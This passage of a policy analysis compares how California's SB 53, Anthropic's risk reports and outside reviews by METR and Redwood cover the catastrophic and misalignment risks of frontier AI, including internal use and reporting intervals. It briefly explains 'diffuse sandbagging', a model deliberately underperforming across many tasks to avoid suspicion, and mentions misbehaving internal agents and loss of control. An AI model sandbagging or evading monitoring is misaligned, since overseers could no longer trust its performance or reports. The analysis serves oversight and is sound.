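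Lawmakers chose this narrow focus deliberately. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts it with more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and privacy. It also lists considerations such as how complex it is to determine whether the law covers a company or model, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training computation and revenue are reasonably easy to determine and verify. A single incident is also relatively easy to prove, because it has a date and identifiable victims. Showing that a model had made 40 million people slightly worse off would require statistics, and several developers' models might have contributed to the harm.

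SB 53 goes further in regulating what developers do with their own models. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers development, storage and use as well as release, so a model can pose such a risk before any customer has access to it. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify (Mayer Brown, 2025). The summaries are confidential, according to Sidley's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers*.

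Covering internal use is useful because most of the agents' activity in the Hugging Face incident came from a model that OpenAI used only internally. But the seven weeks between the first warning and the investigation could have fallen between two quarterly summaries. A summary of assessments also leaves out any use that the company has not assessed.

If a war or a financial panic makes internal agents more dangerous, a developer can mention this in its next quarterly summary, but the quarterly schedule does not require it to reassess the agents when the crisis starts. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers this kind of transparency insufficient, but acknowledges that SB 53 also makes developers' published commitments legally binding. How well the law handles such changes in risk therefore depends partly on what developers have promised.

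### Named models on a stated date

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary set of plans and commitments, separate from the company's documents addressing SB 53. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, so a $1 billion loss would not normally qualify. Anthropic (2026) still listed the version that took effect on July 8, 2026, as current on December 2.

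The policy assigns stakes to several units. The threshold for chemical and biological weapons depends on what a model could help people do. For misalignment, the unit is closer to a deployment, because the threshold concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first inside AI companies and later perhaps in governments. For automated research, the threshold can be the pace of progress, which is measured over a period of time. Anthropic said in November that it had met this threshold.

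Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's models and activities as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It must include every publicly available model, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier reports covered. It must always include internal models that do large-scale research without supervision.

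The latest example is Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*. It has a coverage date of July 15 and focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", which was slightly more capable overall, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. The report separates internal from external use and reversible from irreversible threats. It also treats "diffuse sandbagging" as a separate threat. A model sandbags when it deliberately performs below its ability, and diffuse sandbagging spreads the shortfall over many tasks, so no single task need look suspicious. Small harms can therefore matter to Anthropic if they add up to a catastrophe, but it leaves other small harms to its usage policy and its research on social effects.

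The report raised the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In the document published with Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. The same report disclosed that the company had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Such filters are among the standard protections in Anthropic's policy, so finding the gap required checking this particular use rather than a list of models and their usual safeguards.

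Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of risk reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed alarming things it could have kept to itself. That is a good argument for regular reports on everything a company is doing, rather than one report for each new product.

Between regular reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those models. Because both triggers depend on a model, neither applies if a customer connects an existing model to a water supply or a war makes the same agents more dangerous. Anthropic can leave such changes until the next regular report.

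Just before a new report comes out, the facts in the previous one may be seven months old, because reports are six months apart and their facts can already be 30 days old at publication. A report can therefore be out of date even when it is published. The August report, for example, did not have to cover Claude Opus 5, because Anthropic released the model after July 15.

In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to as much as six, because teams had been testing often at the expense of thoroughness. It introduced the coverage date so that staff would not have to add last-minute developments to a long document. A rushed report could well be worse than an old one, but Anthropic could publish thorough reports every six months and still issue a short update whenever it gives a model much wider access or a crisis begins.

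The policy's units also don't fit together well. The policy requires a full outside review when a report with significant redactions covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research. But Anthropic met that threshold through its pace of progress, not through any one model, so it is unclear which of its models should count as highly capable. The term could reasonably cover every model that contributed, but the policy does not specify this.

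METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes describe their work as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The review appeared on October 20, which was 97 days after the coverage date.

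Risk reports also differ in which models they cover. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an early report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 that also claimed to apply to future models within a specified scope. This saves work, but it is safe only if the scope covers the models' access and uses as well as their abilities. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covers one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's table of contents for a version of that assessment lists a section on observations that could change it. Such a section would be a natural place to name outside events, such as a war, that would require a new assessment.

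METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a period instead. It assesses the misalignment risks of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16. Assessing four companies together can reveal dangers that no single company's report would, such as weak monitoring across the industry. But a month is a short time, and the first warning about OpenAI's agents came more than two months after the period ended.

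A model can also change during the time a report covers, so Redwood Research wants Anthropic's overall assessment to consider whether a model's aims remain stable in use. It found no substantive analysis of loss of control in Google DeepMind's document on Gemini 3.1 or xAI's on Grok 4.1, but Meta's report on Muse Spark did combine its evidence into an overall assessment.

Companies can also respond to a dangerous period even when no rule requires it. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause keeps the newest models away from most water companies for now. It does not by itself restrict what those models do inside Anthropic, and according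 to the August report, internal use is the more likely source of a catastrophe.
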